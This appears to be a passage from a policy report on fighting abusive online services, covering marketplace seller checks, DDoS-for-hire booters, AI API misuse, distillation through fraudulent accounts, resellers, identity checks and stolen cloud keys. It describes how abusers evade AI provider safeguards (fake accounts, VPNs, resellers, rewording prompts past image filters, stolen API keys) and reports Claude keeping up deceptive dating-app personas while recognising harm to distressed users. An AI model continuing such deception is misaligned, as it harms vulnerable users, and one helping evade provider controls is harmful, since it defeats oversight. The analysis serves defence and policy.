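The INFORM Consumers Act, which took effect in June 2023, is meant to make sellers easier to identify before anyone has to sue them. It applies to sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods and take in at least $5,000 through an American marketplace within a year. The marketplace must collect and verify their contact details, tax number and bank account, and suspend sellers who do not comply. Sellers who take in $20,000 or more a year must also give customers their name, address and contact details, although those working from home can withhold part of the address.

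These checks could deter counterfeiters who want to stay anonymous, and they make it harder for a suspended seller to return under the same name. But a seller might still use a borrowed or stolen identity. The 200-sale threshold also lets sellers of expensive goods avoid the checks. Someone selling fake handbags at $250 each could take almost $50,000 through one account before reaching it, then open another.

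The law may affect lawsuits more than who can sell. Goldman suggested in 2023 that it could help brand owners find and sue individual sellers, which would weaken the argument for suing hundreds in secret. After the Kangol ruling, a published address also makes it harder for a plaintiff to serve a Chinese seller by email on the grounds that the seller's address is unknown. The plaintiff may then have to use the treaty's slower procedure, which gives the seller more time to withdraw its money unless a judge has already frozen it.

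Enforcement so far is better evidence of whether marketplaces comply than of whether they sell fewer fakes. In September 2025 Temu, a marketplace with many Chinese sellers, agreed to pay $2 million to settle allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had failed to give shoppers required information about sellers and a proper way to report suspicious activity. To judge the law's effect on counterfeiting, researchers could make test purchases from sellers just above and just below the 200-sale threshold, and check whether suspended sellers reappear under other names.

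## DDoS-for-hire services: payment bans and police seizures

Booters are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. The customer pays for a subscription, types in a target and clicks a button. Booters are a close precedent for abusive AI services such as nudify sites, which also sell subscriptions to people who lack the skill to do what the service does.

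PayPal could withhold money that booters had already earned. When it closed a leading booter's accounts, the booter's income fell by about half, and most of its PayPal customers did not switch to Bitcoin. Police have instead seized booters' domains, which has reduced attacks across the whole market, but only for weeks at a time.

### How booters work

*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) found that a subscription to a DDoS-for-hire service, or booter, usually cost $10 to $300 a month. Subscribers could launch unlimited attacks, and more expensive plans allowed longer attacks and more of them at once. The victims in three booters' records were mostly home connections and game servers, although operators say they help network owners test their own equipment. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions teenagers who used booters to disrupt online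 school exams.

Most booters multiply their traffic by bouncing it off other people's computers. The booter rents a server from a host that allows false return addresses on outgoing traffic. The server sends small requests to misconfigured computers around the world, with the victim's address as the return address, and these computers send much larger replies to the victim. Replies from misconfigured time servers were on average 603 times the size of the requests.

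The technical suppliers were poor targets. Karami and colleagues rented a suitable server for $35 a month, and 15 booters together used more than two million misconfigured devices of a single type. Cloudflare was a better target because all 15 used it to protect their websites, partly from attacks by rival booters. The researchers complained to Cloudflare in June 2014 but had received no reply by the time they wrote their paper. They thought losing Cloudflare would raise booters' costs, though probably not by much.

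### Reporting PayPal accounts

Booters depended heavily on PayPal. One of them, Asylum Stresser, received 99.4% of its revenue through PayPal. Opening a new account at an acquiring bank cost pill sellers $25,000 to $50,000 in capital, fees and potential fines. Asylum took in about $2,100 a month, so one such account would have cost it one to two years' revenue.

For about six weeks from April 2014, Karami and colleagues used software to record which PayPal accounts 60 booters were using. They then reported the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them, so the operators could not withdraw their money. PayPal also searched for other booters itself.

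The researchers followed 23 booters that could take PayPal at least half the time before the reports began. In that period, 70 to 80% of them could take it on a typical day. The share fell to about 50% within a day or two of the reports starting, and later stayed mostly between 10 and 30%. The average PayPal account lasted 7.8 days before the reports and 3.1 days afterwards. Seven of the 23 booters closed, but the study has no comparison group, and small booters often close anyway.

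The other booters made their accounts harder to find. Some sent customers to PayPal through an intermediate website to hide which booter they had come from. Others accepted PayPal only from customers who opened a support ticket, which defeated automated monitoring but meant the operator had to activate each subscription by hand. One booter kept replacing its accounts and used 22 new ones, which lasted less than two days on average. PayPal could therefore keep disrupting payments only if someone kept looking for new accounts.

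### Customers who would not pay in Bitcoin

Most booters also began to accept Bitcoin, which PayPal could not freeze. There was already some evidence that customers disliked paying with it. At Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, 42 of the 225 support tickets came from people who wanted to pay by PayPal. Fewer than 2% of its registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15% at Asylum, though many may have registered out of curiosity because Lizard Stresser had been in the news.

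Better evidence comes from vDOS, which The Register (2016) called the market's leading business. Someone hacked vDOS and leaked its database, which covered two years. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) reports that vDOS earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks in that time. The records begin before PayPal acted against vDOS and continue for about a year afterward.

According to results quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2017), vDOS's monthly revenue peaked at more than $42,000 just before the action and fell to just over $20,000 in the last full month. In August 2015, vDOS received $12,458 less through PayPal than its average for the previous five months, but Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, replacing about half of the loss. vDOS then found other companies to process card payments. Payments through them brought in $18,167 in September but only $1,700 the following June, probably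 because the companies learned what vDOS was selling and closed its accounts.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) found that only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) likewise concluded from the leaked database that such customers were unlikely to switch. Yet monthly Bitcoin revenue roughly doubled, from about $9,000 before August 2015 to nearly $20,000 by the end of the period, when it made up almost all revenue. Much of the increase therefore probably came from new customers willing to use Bitcoin from the start.

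Attacks through vDOS also fell, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. Victims may not have suffered 40,000 fewer attacks a month overall, because customers who left vDOS could have subscribed to another booter. Brunt and colleagues also had incomplete attack records and think they missed the busiest period. If they did, attacks through vDOS fell by more than these figures show.

An anonymous commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that PayPal had been freezing booters' accounts for years and that less than half of the money reached vDOS's owners. If so, the owners may have lost little by moving to Bitcoin, because they could keep what they were paid. The claim is unverified, and attacks fell whether or not it is true. vDOS's costs were in any case low enough for it to stay profitable on $20,000 a month. It closed only in September 2016, when Israeli police arrested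 its two alleged owners.

### Measuring police action

Collier and colleagues tried to measure how arrests and seizures affected attacks from all booters. They used honeypots, computers that imitate the misconfigured machines booters look for. When a booter includes a honeypot in an attack, the honeypot records the victim's address but does not pass on the attack traffic. The honeypots had recorded 97% of one booter's attacks of three common types, but only a third of its attacks overall. As a check, the researchers collected the running totals of attacks that many booters display on their websites.

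Attacks were increasing over time and rose in the school holidays, so Collier and colleagues used a statistical model (negative binomial regression) to predict each week's attacks:

log(expected attacks) = baseline + trend + time of year + effect of any police action

The estimated effect of the December 2018 seizures was −0.393, which means attacks were about 32% below what the model would otherwise have predicted (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68). The table shows the five events with a significant effect between June 2016 and April 2019.

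| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences an author of Mirai, software used for DDoS attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
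| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

These estimates may be too high, because Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks were unusually low and then matched them to events. Arrests and court cases had no consistent effect. The Mirai sentence coincided with the largest fall, but other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. The arrests of vDOS's alleged owners are not in the table. In December 2016, police in several countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booters' customers. Attacks were already low after HackForums closed its booter section, so the model cannot separate the effects of the two events.

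HackForums closed that section after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. The closure took no booter offline, but it removed the place where customers found and compared booters. The result suggests that booters relied on HackForums for advertising much as counterfeit shops relied on Google.

The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters and left the third with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the same seizures using traffic from three major networks and found a smaller fall. Collier and colleagues think this may be because the study covered only four months and so could not adjust for seasonal changes.

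Seizing Webstresser also disrupted smaller booters that apparently resold its attacks. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

### Warning potential customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned young people that DDoS attacks are illegal.

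Attacks on British targets had been rising throughout 2017 but stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. This comparison depends on people mostly attacking targets in their own country, which is plausible because many victims are other gamers. Attacks on British targets began to rise again within a few months of the campaign's end.

Vu and colleagues report that the British adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, and that later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The British campaign probably worked by putting off new customers, since attacks levelled off instead of falling. Many booter customers wrongly believed the services were legal, so a warning could deter them when it would not deter a professional fraudster.

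### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American companies including Cloudflare and the registrar Namecheap helped redirect visitors to a police notice. Vu and colleagues hosted the notice, so they could count the people who tried to reach the seized sites. They also compared four sources of data on attacks. The last column of the table gives their model's estimates as percentages, converted as for the 2018 seizures.

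| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, a network security company (attack types typical of booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Booters' own attack totals are far higher than anything outsiders recorded, so they are a better guide to the direction of change than to the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues summarise the overall fall as 20 to 40%, and it lasted six weeks at most. The police seizures may not have caused all of it, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four sources also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures.

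Of the 48 booters, 25 came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. Most chose a name almost identical to the old one and announced it on the messaging service Telegram, but the new domains got 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. The other 23 never returned. Attacks still recovered, because the two largest booters had escaped the seizures and new ones appeared. Many customers also knew of other booters. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited one seized site also visited another.

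The NCA had prepared for this by setting up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. They received about 7,000 visits in two months, compared with more than 20,000 a day for the real booters before the seizures. The fakes may also have had a wider effect by making customers suspicious, since some HackForums users warned each other to stay away from such sites.

On 5 May 2023 the FBI seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters. All 11 came back, and none of the four sources showed a significant fall in attacks. Nine of the 11 had already lost a domain in December, so their operators had practice, and they typically had a new site working within an hour of registering its domain. The operators and customers who were easiest to discourage had probably left after the first seizures. The second operation was also much smaller and, unlike the first, did not coincide with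 the usual Christmas dip in attacks.

In April 2026 police seized another 53 domains and arrested four people in *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026). They also obtained databases of more than 3 million user accounts and began warning the people they could identify. Most people who register with a booter never pay, so the number of customers is much smaller. The databases still let police contact people who have already used a booter, whereas the NCA's adverts reached only those searching for one.

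### Losing customers or losing an address

The payment ban and the seizures are hard to compare because Brunt and colleagues counted attacks by a single booter, while Vu and colleagues counted attacks by all booters. If Vu and colleagues had examined only the seized booters, the seizures might have looked more effective than the payment ban, because half of those booters closed and the rest lost most of their visitors.

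Losing PayPal probably still does more lasting damage to a booter that stays in business. A booter can cheaply replace a lost domain, and any customer who finds the new address can use the service as before. When vDOS lost PayPal, it kept the same address, but about nine in ten of its PayPal customers did not switch to the alternative payment method. PayPal also acted against many booters at once, so customers who wanted to pay with it had fewer booters to choose from.

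But PayPal can't repeat this success against booters that no longer use it. The honeypots recorded steady growth in attacks in 2017 and 2018, after most booters had begun accepting Bitcoin. Vu and colleagues report that booters have since moved to cryptocurrency, so their current customers are willing to pay with it.

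## AI model APIs: account bans, resellers and identity checks

A company that runs an AI model behind an API sees every request and answer, so it can refuse harmful requests. By contrast, PayPal could cut a booter's income, but its records did not show whom the booter attacked.

However, getting another account is easy. The best evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In several of their cases, abusers returned within days of a ban or moved to another company's model. Refusals by the strongest models seem to have hindered abusers more than bans did, since some settled for weaker models. Both companies choose which cases to publish, and neither has published the kind of before-and-after measurements that researchers made for spam and booters.

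### What a provider can see and do

Investigators learn most by comparing accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company linked thousands of accounts to three Chinese AI labs through network addresses, shared payment methods and other details of the requests. A single prompt could pass for ordinary data analysis, but the campaigns stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

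All these signals have gaps. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but Russian users it banned in August 2026 had hidden their location with VPNs, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A payment card may be stolen. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider does not keep their requests, so investigators cannot read them later. Others reach the model through another company's platform. OpenAI acknowledges in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may then know less about who the user is and what the request is for.

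A provider can refuse requests, ban accounts, ask for proof of identity, or pass its findings to other companies and the police. A refusal may come from the model itself or from separate screening software.

### 11.4 million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed and 0.4% of all bans.

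The 11% probably overstates how often Anthropic bans someone by mistake, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The 0.4% probably understates it, because many people who lose an account unfairly will not appeal. If one in five people banned by mistake appealed and won, there would have been 210,000 mistaken bans, or 1.8% of the total. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself and may sometimes reject a valid one.

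Fake accounts distort the second figure further. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and such an operator presumably replaces a banned account instead of appealing. If Anthropic caught twice as many fake accounts, the share of bans it reversed would fall by almost half, even if it treated honest customers no better.

The total is also a poor measure of serious misuse, because it includes people who broke the terms of service in other ways or used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

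### Three cases from 2026

A network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China best shows how little one provider may see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the apps told users they were meeting real people, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep sending messages.

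The studio divided the work among several companies' models. Claude wrote the personas' side of the conversations, about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to appear on video calls, and an image model made profile pictures. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception and the payments weren't visible in any single exchange. The companies behind the other models probably saw even less that looked suspicious.

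In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character. Better refusals might therefore have stopped some of the messages. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google, but it gives no figures for what happened to the apps afterwards.

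The second case involved Russian espionage. Anthropic found a group using Claude at every stage of its work, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its methods matched public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took email from at least eight. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

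Anthropic could see far more of this operation because Claude carried out much of it, but the group had stolen a great deal by the time Anthropic stepped in. Anthropic also had to infer who the hackers were. It no longer considers technical skill a reliable sign of government involvement, because AI now lets individuals run campaigns that until recently would have needed a skilled team. Once hackers move stolen data to their own computers, a provider cannot see what they do with it, and banning them does not recover it.

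The third case began with a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its members used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages to victims and forge documents. Some also used it to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and a few conversations mentioned people trying to escape. Some of the scammers may therefore have been trafficked themselves.

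OpenAI could read the drafts, but the scammers spoke to their victims on WhatsApp and Telegram and collected the money elsewhere. OpenAI thinks, based on the scammers' messages, that they may have contacted hundreds of people. It does not know how much the victims lost and could not verify the scammers' claims that some had lost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI banned the accounts and tried to make it harder for the network to return. It had already banned Cambodia-linked scammers in cases it published in February, June and October 2025 (OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025)). These cases suggest that bans have not deterred the region's scammers from using ChatGPT, but they don't show that any one ban failed, because the gangs may have been different.

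A provider may also see only an operation's internal reporting. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts linked to a front research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make the propaganda itself. Losing ChatGPT would have made their reports slower to write but would not have closed the centre.

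In the dating and scam cases, messaging companies and app stores had evidence that the AI companies lacked. Sharing information is therefore unusually valuable, as it would have been for the phishing takedown companies that did not share their lists.

### Coming back after a ban

The clearest account of what happens after a ban concerns a platform that gave dozens of life-sciences researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic's screening software blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was due to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can also help people develop vaccines.

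Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised its location, and alerted governments and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through subscriptions under new identities, while its customers continued to reach Claude through partner companies with zero data retention.

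Claude's refusals had more effect than the ban. Claude kept rejecting the most sensitive requests, so the operator sent biology questions to more permissive models. The refusals did not stop the chikungunya project, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

Earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the abusers OpenAI banned were increasingly using several companies' models. One influence operation, probably Russian, returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators.

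### Distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from copying a competitor's model without permission in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Unauthorised copying is harder to carry out through a few accounts because it requires a very large number of outputs.

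Citing national security, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs that want it have to use resellers or false accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. In September it reported much larger numbers, which the table compares with those from February.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
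|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's total alone is more than nine times the February figure for three labs. But the two disclosures cover different labs and possibly different activities, and the February one does not give the length of each campaign. In September Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers its answers and saved exchanges for training.

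Better detection may explain part of the rise. In a June letter, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If it had run at that rate from 24 June, when Constantin reported the letter, to the end of July, it would have added about 114 million exchanges. The total would then have been 143 million, still less than the 151 million Anthropic later counted for May to July. Either the June count stopped well before the letter became public, or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed.

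When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts carried nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 860 each. At that rate, a hypothetical setup cost of $10 per account would come to just over one cent per exchange if Anthropic banned the account after one day, and about a tenth of a cent if the ban took ten days. Anthropic would have to ban accounts within hours, or ban every pool at once, to make much difference.

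These accusations come from a company that competes with the labs and has campaigned for limits on chip exports to China, but they have some official support. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a joint warning about distillation by Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and said they had targeted OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude. The agencies accepted that distillation itself is legitimate but objected to misusing accounts and trying to get around providers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

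### Unofficial resellers

The dating apps, the biology platform and most of the distillation campaigns relied on API resellers, some of which use stolen keys. A reseller may send requests from a scammer, a student and an AI lab to the developer through the same account.

The best independent study of this market, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), searched the code published with academic papers for the addresses of unofficial services. It found 17 resellers used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places, such as China, where the model developers restrict access. Price and difficulty paying the developers directly are other reasons for using a reseller.

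The operators of 15 of the 17 resellers did not disclose a verifiable identity, and only one reseller had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the study came out, but new ones are easy to start because free software handles much of the work. Eleven of the 17 used this software. This market looks more like bulletproof hosting than high-risk card processing.

Resellers' customers do not always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three popular resellers, comparing their answers to test questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed to match the model advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, a Google model scored 84% through Google's own API but about 37% through the resellers. The test can't prove which model produced an answer, and the results may not apply to the other 14 resellers. Still, an abuser who has to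 use a reseller may get worse answers than the developer's own customers do, which is a disadvantage even if the developer never finds the account.

Closing resellers would also hurt people with no harmful purpose, such as the researchers who wrote many of these papers. But Anthropic says that resellers often save customers' conversations without telling them and that some sell the records to AI labs. SenseTime, another Chinese lab, bought such records for distillation. A lab can therefore buy Claude's answers from a data vendor without having an account that Anthropic could ban.

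### Settling for weaker models

Strong refusals seem to have worked better than bans against Zhipu, the Chinese lab known abroad as Z.ai. Before releasing a new model in 2026, Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards on this subject, which are stricter than those on Anthropic's other models, made the answers less useful. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on Fable, and its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

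This is displacement, but Zhipu had to accept a setup it had not originally chosen, using the other company's model to solve the problems and Opus 4.6 mainly to mark the answers. Anthropic does not say how much this reduced the quality of Zhipu's training data, and the other company's model may have been nearly as good as Fable. If so, Anthropic's safeguards mainly moved the problem to a competitor.

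A second case supports the same conclusion. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic attributes the researcher's use of only these models to the screening on its stronger ones, and estimates that the weaker models provided mostly clerical help.

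Abusers clearly value having the best model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The developer of the strongest model can therefore put abusers at a real disadvantage by refusing harmful requests, as long as other companies' models and open-weight alternatives are clearly worse. That disadvantage shrinks as the alternatives catch up.

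Refusals also cannot separate good and bad uses of the same knowledge. Anthropic describes two research programmes on venoms and toxins that its screening software mostly let through. The work could produce painkillers and other drugs, or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts because the researchers were in countries it does not serve, and it concluded that screening must be combined with checks on who the customer is.

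### Identity checks on suspicious accounts

When Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who does not provide it. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the customer must photograph a physical passport, driving licence or other government identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations have to give a registered name, address and business number.

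Identity checks should do more against abuse that needs many accounts. If Anthropic checked every account, a lab with 5,000 of them would need thousands of identity documents, and perhaps thousands of faces to match, while a romance scammer may need only one. Some abusers will use borrowed or stolen identities, as some marketplace sellers do. Checking a reseller's identity does not identify its customers. Anthropic has not said how many accounts it has checked or how many failed, so there is no way yet to tell how well the policy works.

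Some customers object to the loss of privacy. When Anthropic introduced the checks in April 2026, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that users worried the company might store their data or use it for something else. People ask chatbots about their health, relationships and politics, and a passport can link those conversations to a named person. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the images and that Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. It also says it does not use them to train models. Anthropic may still have to hand over identity data in response to a valid legal demand.

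The checks will also exclude some honest people. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital identity cards or temporary paper documents, so someone waiting for a replacement passport might lose access for weeks. Checking only suspicious accounts limits this harm, but a traveller or someone who uses a VPN for privacy may look suspicious.

### Vetted access to the least restricted models

Identity checks can also let providers give trustworthy customers more access than the public gets. Security work needs this most, because a tester hired by a bank to break into its network asks a model for much the same help as a thief would. Many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

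OpenAI responded in April 2026 by offering less restricted models to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves and should instead rely on objective criteria such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

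By August the programme, now called Daybreak, had two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the screening software around OpenAI's ordinary model, while Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on a set of advanced requests, such as finding ways to bypass a login. The newest Red model completed 95.0% of them, while the ordinary model completed 1.5% without Blue access and 2.0% with it. A criminal with only Blue access therefore gains almost nothing on these requests, so OpenAI's decisions about whom to admit to Red matter most.

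Applicants have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the model. OpenAI also considers their intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which leaves more room for judgement than the objective criteria it proposed in April. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

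Anthropic first gave its Mythos models only to selected partners because, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, no developer it knew of had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It now sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has the safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which is only for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work.

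| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

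Anthropic also restricts resale. A security company needs separate approval to use this access for its clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients write their own prompts. At least for this programme, these rules block the route by which the biology platform's customers reached Claude.

The main privacy objection is that Anthropic normally keeps vetted customers' requests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says they are kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some customers that already have zero data retention are exempt. A security team's requests may describe unfixed weaknesses in its employer's systems, so a leak could be very damaging. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring could now make customers' use of the models visible to government. Anthropic is developing a system that would let customers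 store the data themselves while Anthropic's software still checks for misuse.

Vetting also favours established organisations. Independent researchers cannot get beyond Defense Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which may deter foreign organisations from applying. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion, without involving a court.

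An approved account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer let them use long-lived keys.

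## Stolen cloud credentials for AI models

Account bans and identity checks are based on the assumption that the person using an account is the person who opened it. But a thief who steals an API key, the string of characters that a customer's software uses to log in, can run AI models through the account of a real company that has passed every check, and the company gets the bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

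Providers can revoke a stolen key, but thieves often have others. Capping the charges on each key would probably limit losses more. But providers have little incentive to impose caps if they can bill the victim for the thief's usage.

### A verified customer's account

Customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, had to give accurate contact details and meet eligibility criteria, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). In late July 2024, Microsoft found someone using stolen keys to make prohibited images. The thieves avoided Microsoft's checks because the keys belonged to customers who had already passed them.

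Stolen access appeals to the people that providers' checks are meant to keep out. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that some thieves sold access to people banned from AI services and to buyers in sanctioned countries. Red Sky Alliance, a security firm, notes that a request made with a stolen but valid login looks to the cloud provider just like the customer's own.

Banning the account would punish the victim, which may depend on the model to run its own products. When Microsoft confirms abuse on Azure OpenAI, it emails the customer and usually gives it a chance to fix the problem. This works better against theft than against a dishonest customer, because the warning goes to the victim, not the abuser. But the thief can keep using the model until someone reads the email. Revoking the key is quicker and leaves the account open, though the customer's software that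 uses the key will stop working until it has a new one.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft revoked the first stolen key it found in July 2024, but its staff soon saw more on an anonymous message board. Microsoft named the group responsible Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. One program gave users a simple form for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and another sent each request to Microsoft with a stolen key. Users therefore didn't need an Azure account or programming skill.

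The complaint alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's filters blocked some requests, but users reworded them and shared what worked. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court allowed Microsoft to seize the website aitism.net, which the news site teiss describes as a central hub for the operation. Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, expected evidence from the seizure to help Microsoft identify the people behind the service and learn how they made money.

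As soon as the case became public in January 2025, members of the group began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One anonymous sender claimed that one service selling access through stolen keys had more than 3,500 users, though Microsoft has not confirmed this.

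The tips helped Microsoft name four defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam on 27 February. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

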